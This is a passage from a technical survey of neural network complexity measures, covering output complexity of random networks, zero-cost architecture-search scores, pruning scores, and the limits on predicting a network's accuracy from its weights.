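Researchers can also compress a network's outputs instead of its weights. They have mostly done this for networks with random weights, to find out what kind of function an architecture computes before training. Other scores for untrained networks are meant to predict which architecture will perform best once trained. Both kinds of measure describe an architecture together with a rule for drawing its initial weights, so they give neither the architecture's capacity nor the realised complexity of a trained network.

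### Two measures of output complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network with two inputs on a 64 by 64 grid covering the square from $-1$ to 1. They treat the 4,096 outputs as a greyscale picture and use a Fourier transform to write it as a sum of waves. If $|\tilde f(k)|$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$, the complexity is the average frequency, weighted by strength:

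$$C_{\text{Fourier}} = \frac{\sum_{k \ne 0} |\tilde f(k)|\, \lVert k \rVert}{\sum_{k \ne 0} |\tilde f(k)|}$$

On a one-dimensional grid of four points, the outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 contain only a wave of frequency 1, apart from their average, so the complexity is 1. The outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 contain only a wave of frequency 2, and the complexity is 2. (A version in the paper's appendix also counts frequency zero, so adding a constant to every output would change it.)

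Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how well a string of outputs compresses. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has no copy starting earlier in the string. The last word may be a repeat. For a string of $n$ zeros and ones, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, average the number of words $N_w$ over both reading directions:

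$$K_{LZ}(x) = \frac{\log_2 n}{2}\big[N_w(x_1 \dots x_n) + N_w(x_n \dots x_1)\big]$$

A string of identical digits gets the value $\log_2 n$. For strings of eight digits, $\log_2 n = 3$:

| String | Words, forwards | Words, backwards | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | Special case | Special case | 3 |
| 01010101 | 0, 1, 010101 | 1, 0, 101010 | 9 |
| 00010111 | 0, 001, 011, 1 | 1, 110, 100, 0 | 12 |

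Teney and colleagues first sort the outputs into ten levels between the lowest and the highest, then count the words.

Both measures depend only on the function's values on the grid, so the rescaling symmetry does not affect them. Doubling every output does not change them either, an advantage over the Jacobian norm and the Lipschitz constant. They require only synthetic inputs, but a full grid is practical only in very few dimensions. With 64 values per input, a grid over three inputs already has 262,144 points. For images, Teney and colleagues instead sampled points along straight lines between random corners of the input cube.

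### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 binary digits describes the whole function, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew $10^8$ random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

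Some functions appeared many times in the $10^8$ draws, which would almost certainly have contained no repeats if all functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. In a larger sample of $10^{10}$ settings, the frequency of the $r$-th most common function was close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$. By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all settings.

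They explain the pattern with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K(f) + b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters compute $f$, $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the architecture but not on $f$. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity would halve the maximum probability. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it does not prove that some functions are much more common than others, so the sampling experiment is still necessary.

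Simpler functions were also more probable under other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula the researchers could find for the function. In a larger test, they drew random weights for a convolutional network and looked at how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Simpler labellings were again more probable, although this test needed real images.

### Activation function, depth and weight size

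Simplicity is not a property of all neural networks. Teney and colleagues varied the components of random networks and measured how the complexity of the outputs changed:

| Change | Effect on output complexity |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | None |
| More layers or larger weights, with ReLU | Almost none |
| More layers or larger weights, with GELU and similar functions | Slight increase |
| More layers or larger weights, with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations | Large increase |
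| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Low complexity at any depth |
| Gating (multiplying two signals inside the network) | Increase, even with ReLU |

The ReLU result is easiest to understand without biases, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number then only multiplies the output by a constant, which changes neither measure. Larger weights make a tanh unit switch more abruptly between its limits of −1 and 1, which fits the chaotic phase of random tanh networks.

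The effect of depth may depend on how the weights are drawn. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' ReLU networks, going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, but going to five and then eight shifted the distribution back towards simple ones.

Output complexity and region count respond differently to width. A wider random ReLU network has more linear regions, but Teney and colleagues found that its Fourier complexity stays the same. The additional boundaries apparently add many small bends without making the function oscillate faster.

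The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. Replacing the GELU activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

### How much of the bias remains after training

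Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether training favours the same functions as random sampling. They trained the small network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs and recorded which function it found each time. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would compute each function. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter.

The agreement was much worse when the random weights were assumed to have a smaller variance. Ordinary SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so the networks were trained with Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on examples the network gets wrong. The estimates also came from an approximation based on infinitely wide networks.

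A bias towards simple functions helps only if the task has a simple solution. Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of integers from 0 to 15 and trained them to say whether the sum modulo $M$ was at most $M/2$. For smaller $M$, the correct answer switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data for $M = 10$, 7 and 4, but generalised only for $M = 10$.

Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations learned all three versions of the task. The researchers adjusted the networks' initial complexity by multiplying the signal by a constant before each activation function. The best constant was larger for the more complex versions, which fits the idea that a network does best when its initial complexity suits the target function. But some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the complexity isn't enough.

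High complexity does not help a network generalise if the network has no bias towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network that gives every frequency equal weight, and with random parameters its output looks like white noise. After they trained it on some of the pixels of a photograph, it reproduced those pixels perfectly but predicted the others essentially at random.

The Fourier complexity of ReLU networks learning the photograph started low and rose during training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer returned it to its initial level, so the added complexity depended on how the weights were arranged. In tanh, sine and Gaussian networks, some of the added complexity remained after shuffling, because training had also made some weights much larger.

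A network's initial function seems to matter less than its architecture. In a preliminary experiment, Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones. The fast waves persisted at first but disappeared with enough training. The researchers conclude that the architecture influences the function both before and after training, and that a complex initial function does not cause the trained one to be complex.

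### Scores for choosing an architecture

Neural architecture search automatically compares many network designs. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed scores, usually called zero-cost proxies, that take a few seconds or less to compute on an untrained network.

The Zen-score measures how much an untrained network's features change when its input changes slightly. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, a survey, give a formula that amounts to

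$$\text{Zen} = \log \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_e(x) - f_e(x + \alpha\varepsilon) \rVert_F + \sum_i \log \bar\sigma_i$$

Here $f_e$ is the network without its final layers, $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are random noise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The second term corrects for batch normalisation, which hides how much each layer amplifies the signal. $\bar\sigma_i$ is the typical spread in layer $i$. If the features change by 0.1 and two normalisation layers divide the signal by 2 and 3, the score is $\log(0.1 \times 2 \times 3) = \log 0.6 \approx -0.51$.

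A higher Zen-score is supposed to indicate a better architecture. This is the opposite of what Novak and colleagues found in trained networks, where lower sensitivity near the data correlated with better generalisation. Both can be true, because the Zen-score is used to compare untrained architectures on noise, while Novak and colleagues compared trained networks on real images.

Activation-pattern scores compare the activation patterns of the inputs in a batch. The simplest score is the number of distinct patterns. If three inputs have the patterns 1100, 1100 and 0110 (1 for a unit that is on, 0 for one that is off), the score is 2. The score cannot distinguish between networks that give every input its own pattern, because it equals the batch size for all of them.

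A score called NASWOT avoids this limit by measuring how different the patterns are. For a network with $A$ ReLU units, it builds a matrix from the number of units $d_H(c_i, c_j)$ that differ between the patterns of images $i$ and $j$:

$$H_{ij} = A - d_H(c_i, c_j), \qquad \text{score} = \log \lvert \det H \rvert$$

Each entry counts the units on which two images agree. (Li and colleagues' formula puts the number of linear regions in place of $A$, but the entries count agreements only if $A$ is the length of the pattern.) With four units and two images, the score rises as the patterns move apart:

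| Patterns | Units that differ | Determinant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 and 1101 | 1 | $16 - 9 = 7$ | 1.95 |
| 1100 and 0110 | 2 | $16 - 4 = 12$ | 2.48 |
| 1100 and 0011 | 4 | $16 - 0 = 16$ | 2.77 |

The NASWOT score also increases directly with network size. If a network has twice as many units and the same proportion of them differ between each pair of images, every entry in the matrix doubles, which adds $64 \ln 2 \approx 44$ to the score for a batch of 64 images.

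These scores differ in the data they need. The Zen-score uses random noise, and a score called Synflow uses an input of all ones. NASWOT normally uses a batch of real images without labels. Many other scores, including SNIP, GraSP and the gradient norm, compute gradients of the loss, so they normally need labels too.

### The record against parameter count

Parameter count is the obvious baseline, since larger networks are often more accurate. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) evaluated 13 scores on 28 tasks. The scores included parameter count and FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process an input. NASWOT and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations with accuracy overall. SNIP and GraSP did well on one popular benchmark, but parameter count and FLOPs did better on average on the others.

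Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, compared a larger set of scores on four collections of architectures whose trained accuracy is already known. In NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-101, the architectures differ in their operations and connections. TransNAS-Bench-101 covers several vision tasks. In the last collection, part of NATS-Bench, only the widths of the layers vary. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, including one for SWAP, another score based on activation patterns:

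| Score | Inputs | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | None | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Zen-score | Noise | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Synflow | All ones | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| NASWOT | Images | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SWAP | Images | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ZiCo | Images and labels | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

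Yang and colleagues write that no single score robustly beats parameter count or FLOPs. ZiCo is a partial exception in their results. It beats parameter count in all four collections, though by only 0.02 when just the widths vary, but it uses gradients of the loss. None of the scores that work without labels beats parameter count in all four collections. One of them, MeCo, correlates strongly in each, but the correlation changes sign when only the widths vary, so a user would have to know in advance whether to prefer high or low values.

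NASWOT's weak results here seem to conflict with its good record in the 2022 study. One reason may be that the earlier study did not include the collection in which only widths vary, where NASWOT does much worse than parameter count.

A measure can also correlate highly with accuracy over a whole collection mostly because it separates bad architectures from good ones. Li and colleagues found that the correlations, including the one for parameter count, usually fell sharply when they looked only at the most accurate 5% of architectures. The Zen-score on NAS-Bench-201 was an exception, but the architecture it ranked highest there reached 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.1% for the one with the most parameters and 73.5% for the best available.

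The scores work better within one family of designs. Among ResNets and Wide ResNets, Li and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9 for the Zen-score, but also for parameter count. Combining scores can help because they carry partly different information. When Krishnakumar and colleagues added all 13 scores to a model that learns to predict accuracy from already trained architectures, its rank correlation improved by up to 42%.

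A little training provides information that these scores lack. Yang and colleagues combined five of them into one ranking, then briefly trained about 6% of the architectures and used their early learning curves to correct the ranking. When only the widths varied, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.89. To check that the curves were responsible, they repeated the correction on another collection after shuffling the curves among the architectures, and the improvement disappeared. In a collection of recurrent language networks, the best score before training had a correlation of only 0.31, compared with about 0.92 for the validation loss after eight epochs.

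### Neural expressiveness before and after training

Maroudis and Xydis (2025), in *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression*, propose an activation-pattern score for pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller. They score each filter of a convolutional network separately. For a batch of $N$ images, they record where the filter's output is positive and average the differences over all pairs of images:

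$$\text{NEXP} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_H(s_i, s_j)$$

Suppose a filter has four output positions and gives the patterns 1100, 1000 and 0011 for three images. The pairs differ in 1, 4 and 3 positions, so the score is $8/3 \approx 2.67$. A filter that responds in the same places to every image scores zero, and the method removes the lowest-scoring filters first.

The score needs only a small batch of images. For four networks on CIFAR-10, values from 60 randomly chosen samples almost exactly matched values from a quarter of the training set, with a cosine similarity above 0.998 after training. This result doesn't show that the method works without real images.

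Maroudis and Xydis also argue that the score depends strongly on a network's initial state and can therefore guide pruning before training. They mapped the scores of all filters before and after training and compared the maps using cosine similarity and structural similarity, a measure that compares local patterns in images. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps.

| Network | Cosine, all layers | Cosine, first five layers | Structural, all layers | Structural, first five layers |
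|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| VGG-19 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The high cosine similarities are weak evidence of stability because the scores are never negative. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The structural similarity over all layers is close to zero. The first few layers seem to keep part of their pattern, but the maps as a whole are much less stable than the cosines suggest. A rank correlation between the filters' scores before and after training would be a better test.

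The pruning results do not depend on that claim. In a trained ResNet-56, removing filters to reduce the parameter count by a factor of 2.9 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.41 percentage points. When used to prune networks before training, the score beat Synflow by 1.2% on average at compression of up to 100-fold, but did worse at higher compression.

### Choosing a network versus following its training

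A score computed from random weights is fixed for a given architecture, apart from variation between draws of the weights. Like parameter count, it does not change during training, and it is the same whether the network later learns correct labels or memorises random ones. It can therefore help someone choose an architecture, but it cannot show whether training is working or when a network begins to overfit.

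Recomputing a score at each checkpoint makes it a different measure, one of the current function or its activations. If the score barely changes during training, as may be partly true of neural expressiveness in the early layers, it could help decide what to prune before training but would reveal little about learning. Maroudis and Xydis compare only the start and end of training, so their results don't show whether the changes in between follow the loss.

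Fourier complexity is more promising for tracking a training run, since it rose clearly as ReLU networks learned the photograph. Shuffling the weights at each checkpoint would also give a baseline for how much of the complexity comes from their arrangement. But the rise was to be expected, because a detailed photograph requires a complex function. The same rise could come from learning the picture or from fitting noise in its pixels, and Teney and colleagues did not test whether the measure changes direction when test error does.

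## What parameters alone cannot determine

Even a perfect measure of a network's complexity would not determine its accuracy, because accuracy also depends on facts outside the network. Trained parameters do contain traces of their training data, and researchers have used these traces to predict accuracy, but only after calibrating their predictions on networks whose accuracy they already knew.

### Reversing the labels

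The basic argument has three premises:

1. The architecture and parameters fix the function. Anyone who loads the same weights gets the same output for each input.
2. Accuracy depends on the function, the inputs the network receives and the correct label for each input.
3. Two tasks can have the same inputs but different correct labels.

Suppose a network sorts 100 photographs into two classes and matches the correct labels on 90 of them. If a second task uses the same photographs but reverses every label, the network matches only 10. Its parameters, inputs and outputs have not changed, so neither have its region count, local complexity, Jacobian norm and weight spectrum. A formula that calculated accuracy from these measures would have to return both 90% and 10%. Therefore, no label-free measure can determine accuracy without some assumption about the labels.

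The same argument applies to rankings. If another network is right on 80 photographs in the first task, it is right on 20 in the second, so the network that does worse on the first task does better on the second.

Knowing a network's parameters as well as its function usually adds little useful information. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of parameter settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling of the units. For these networks, the parameters add only the units' order and scale, which don't affect accuracy.

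Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labels from a related setting are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new one. Even someone who knows everything about the labelled data in the first setting and the unlabelled inputs in the new one needs an assumption that fixes how the new labels depend on the inputs.

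For example, suppose half the patients at a clinic are ill, and 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a cough. At a second clinic, 68% of patients have a cough. If ill and healthy patients there each cough as often as they do at the first clinic, 80% of the patients are ill. If instead patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be ill as they are at the first clinic, about 61% are ill. A classifier that always predicts illness would be 80% accurate in the first case and about 61% accurate in the second, and we can't tell from the coughs alone which case is real.

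### Functions that agree on all the data

There is a parallel argument about inputs. Let $T$ be the tent map, and compare two functions on a task whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + T(T(T(x - 2)))$$

The extra term in $g$ zigzags for inputs between 2 and 3 and is zero everywhere else, so the functions give the same output for every input in the task.

| Measure | $f$ | $g$ |
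|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces on the whole line | 1 | 10 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 9 |
| Linear pieces between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length distortion between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on any task with inputs between 0 and 1 | Same as $g$ | Same as $f$ |

A whole-domain measure can also change during training while the network's behaviour on the data stays the same. The units that compute the zigzag are off for all inputs between 0 and 1, so they get no gradient from the data. Weight decay would still shrink their weights and flatten the zigzag. The Lipschitz constant would fall from 9 towards 1, and someone tracking this constant might conclude that the network was learning a simpler solution, although no prediction on the data had changed.

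Counting regions is hard for large networks, but more computing power would not help, because the counts here are exact and still unrelated to accuracy on the task.

Measuring only near real inputs solves this problem, but it can miss behavior that matters if the inputs later change. For example, measurements between 0 and 1 cannot reveal that $g$ has slopes of 9 and $-7$ between 2 and 3, where a user might later give it inputs. The label-reversal argument also still applies to a measure restricted to real inputs.

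### A theorem about estimating error

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result, in which the estimate may also use the training set and its labels. The paper studies generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a network's error on new inputs. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the actual error for every learning algorithm and every task. The paper proves that in the overparameterised setting, no bound that uses only the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight.

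Here, a collection of tasks is "overparameterised" for a given number of training examples if no algorithm can reliably reach a low error on a task drawn at random from the collection. This typically happens when a network has far more parameters than training examples.

The numerical version uses the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which an architecture can give every possible pattern of two labels. With $n$ training examples, where $n \le d/2$ and $d$ is large, every estimator of the error has some algorithm and task for which, about half the time or more, it is wrong by at least roughly

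$$\frac{d - n}{4d}$$

At $n = d/2$, that is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

To see why, take 1,000 images and choose the correct label of each by tossing a coin. A training set contains 500 of them. Now compare two learners, both of which fit the training set perfectly:

- A lucky learner always outputs the correct labels for all 1,000 images. Its error is zero.
- A guessing learner picks at random from all the labellings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the 500 unseen images wrong, so its error over all 1,000 is about 25%.

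In both cases the estimator receives 500 labelled images and a function that fits them. Because the correct labels are random too, each combination of images, labels and function is as likely with one learner as with the other. The estimator therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and any single estimate is at least 12.5 points away from 0% or from 25%.

A label-free measure of the function uses less information than this estimator, so it has the same limit. A label-free measure of the parameters has it too, because both learners could use the same parameter setting for each labelling.

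Knowing the learning algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some suitable group of tasks well, its error on other tasks must be hard to estimate. In one example with 11 possible labels, the learned function is either right on every input or wrong on ten out of eleven. When the task and training set are both random, every estimator for the algorithms they consider is off by about 45 percentage points or more with a probability above 40%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss.

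As Gastpar and colleagues point out, the theorem does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and task. It also does not rule out correlations within one family of models. The proof relies on tasks with coin-flip labels, whereas the labels of real photographs follow patterns that ordinary training can find. Ranking models also does not require an accurate estimate of each one's error. A measure that overestimated every network's error by 20 points would still put the networks in the right order.

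Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state which tasks or algorithms it is meant for. The same advice makes sense for complexity measures. Alpha could rank ResNets trained on ImageNet without contradicting the theorem, but it could not reveal the quality of every network.

### Traces of training in the weights

The best reply to these arguments is that trained weights are not drawn at random from all possible parameter settings. People train networks on real data with mostly correct labels, and the weights depend on both.

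There is direct evidence that weights contain information about the training data. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) assembled small image classifiers with the same architecture, each trained on one of 20 datasets. They compressed each network's weights into a short list of numbers and guessed its training dataset from the networks with the most similar lists. The guess was right 77% of the time, and 98% when they used samples from the datasets to shape the compression. The collection contains five late checkpoints from each training run, so the 77% would be too high if a network's closest matches were other checkpoints from its own run. Asefaw and colleagues also note that the data's effect on the weights competes with the effects of training settings, random noise and weight symmetries.

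Weights can also reveal individual training examples. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's data, was in a network's training set. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested whether weight spectra can predict how well such an attack will work. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables, and attacked each one with a strong method that requires training 64 extra networks for comparison. The table gives rank correlations with two measures of the attack's success:

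| Measure | Overall success, CIFAR-10 | Overall success, Volkert | Success with few false alarms, CIFAR-10 | Success with few false alarms, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted overall success better than the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Volkert, even though only the gap requires labels. This advantage may come from network size. Larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith say stable rank seems to act mainly as a proxy for capacity in their networks. Comparing networks of the same shape would test this, but the study has only four networks of each shape per dataset.

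Stable rank also failed to predict the attacker's success consistently when the attacker could misidentify at most one in 1,000 non-members as members, which is the more realistic threat. Preen and Smith did not test whether a formula fitted to one dataset works on the other. Their results therefore justify studying spectra as a quick privacy check, but not yet relying on them for that purpose.

### Predicting accuracy from weights

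The strongest evidence that weights contain information about accuracy comes from predictors trained to estimate accuracy from weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 small convolutional networks on each of four image datasets. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 parameters, but their training settings varied widely. For each dataset, the researchers trained a predictor on the weights and test accuracies of half the networks, then tested it on the other half.

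Their best predictor didn't read the parameters one by one. It used 56 statistics: the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same for the biases. These are the results for networks trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10:

| Information used by the predictor | Variation in test accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| 56 layer-by-layer statistics | 98.4% |
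| All 4,970 parameters | 97.0% |
| Parameters of the final layer | 96.9% |
| Seven training settings, without the parameters | 93.4% |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 91.4% |

These predictions are very good, so the label-reversal argument doesn't prevent useful estimates in practice. Simple statistics of this kind still serve as a baseline for newer predictors, for example in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026).

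But the task was easier than choosing between good models, because many of the networks were no better than chance. A predictor could explain much of the variation by recognising failed training. One clue was the size of the biases, which all started at zero. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, the largest final-layer bias stayed below 0.1 in those that performed near chance and exceeded 0.1 in the rest.

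The results show that the weights can be used to estimate how well a network learned its training data. Training and test accuracy were almost equal throughout the collection, so the results don't show whether the weights can also be used to detect overfitting.

The predictor's estimate can also change when the network's function barely changes or does not change at all. Multiplying all the parameters by 0.1 or 0.001 moved the predicted accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on average. Unterthiner and colleagues treat networks that differ only by such a factor as equally accurate, but this is exactly true only if the layers after the first have no biases.

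### Labels in the calibration

Building such a predictor requires labels, even though using it does not. Unterthiner and colleagues needed the test accuracy of thousands of networks to learn which weight statistics predict high accuracy. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, using each agent's average reward in environments it had never encountered as the label.

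Simpler measures often need labels too. Wilson and colleagues set the scale of their free energy at the epoch with the lowest test loss. In the contest networks that showed Simpson's paradox, researchers would have needed known accuracies to tell whether a low alpha was a good sign when comparing networks of different depths.

Calibration replaces the missing labels with an assumption that new networks relate to their tasks as the networks used for calibration did. If a predictor estimates 90% accuracy for a network and someone reverses the task's labels after training, the predictor still returns 90%, because its estimate applies to the task the network trained on.

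The estimate can be wrong even for that task, because the weights depend on the labels used in training but don't reveal whether those labels were right. Suppose a hospital trains a two-class network and accidentally swaps "ill" and "healthy" throughout the training set. If the initial weights of the two outputs are also swapped, every training step is the same as it would have been with correct labels, except that the outputs are reversed. The final network has the same hidden layers and the same two sets of output weights, but in the opposite order. If the correctly trained network would have been 90% accurate, this one is 10% accurate. Yet both have the same norms, weight spectra and region counts, and the same values for all 56 of Unterthiner and colleagues' statistics.

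When real inputs are available, a network's confidence can be a better basis than its weights for estimating its error. Garg and colleagues use labelled examples from the original setting to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of examples below it equals the network's error rate. They then estimate the error rate in a new setting as the share of unlabelled inputs below that threshold. This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on various image and text datasets. Their theorem implies that it, too, must fail for some changes in the data.

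### New datasets and new architectures

A calibrated predictor is most useful if it also works on networks unlike those used to build it. Unterthiner and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on networks from one dataset and using it to rank networks from another. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy:

| Predictor built on | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
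|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Even the lowest value, 0.60, means that the predictor put about 80% of pairs in the right order. The predicted accuracies were much less reliable than the ordering, because the same architecture reaches very different accuracies on easy and hard datasets. Most of the MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while no CIFAR-10 network in the collection exceeded 56%, and a predictor built on the MNIST networks cannot account for that difference.

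Changing the architecture caused a larger drop. Unterthiner and colleagues took a predictor built on the small CIFAR-10 networks, restricted it to statistics of the final layer and applied it to 216 much larger ResNets. Its rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Its correlation with training accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50, which again suggests that it mostly detects how well a network fits its training data. Ranking the ResNets by their training accuracy gave correlations with test accuracy of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

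Some later predictors can't be tried on a new architecture because they require every network to have the same number of layers and the same layer widths, as *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) points out. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, designed a predictor without this restriction. It represents a network as a graph and gives the same estimate regardless of how the units within a layer are ordered.

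The test used 1,200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, covering 100 architectures with 12 training recipes each. The predictor learned from some of the architectures and ranked the 12 networks within each of the others by their average loss. Its rank correlation was 0.80 on new architectures of similar size and 0.75 on larger ones, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for the best earlier methods. The size of the loss was harder to predict than the ranking, and the squared error more than doubled on the larger architectures.

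Transfer was much better than in the ResNet test, but the change was also smaller. All the networks were vision transformers trained on one dataset, and every architecture used the same 12 recipes, which differed in learning rate and amount of training data. A predictor could therefore do well by identifying the recipe from the weights and learning which recipes usually work. Kozyra and Bronstein have not tested transfer to other model families or tasks, and they warn that predictions can be unreliable outside the range they evaluated.

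Predictors based on a network's outputs may transfer better to a new architecture. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) uses measurements from a training run to predict how a network's performance will degrade on data unlike its training data. The researchers built the predictor on convolutional networks and also tested it on fully connected ones. When it used only parameter and gradient measurements, its accuracy was 65% on new runs of the convolutional networks and 38% on the fully connected ones. When it used only output statistics, its accuracy was 66% on the convolutional networks and 65% on the fully connected ones. One likely reason is that outputs have the same meaning in both kinds of network, whereas the typical size of a weight or gradient depends on the architecture. The fully connected test included only 49 training runs, but the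 difference is large.
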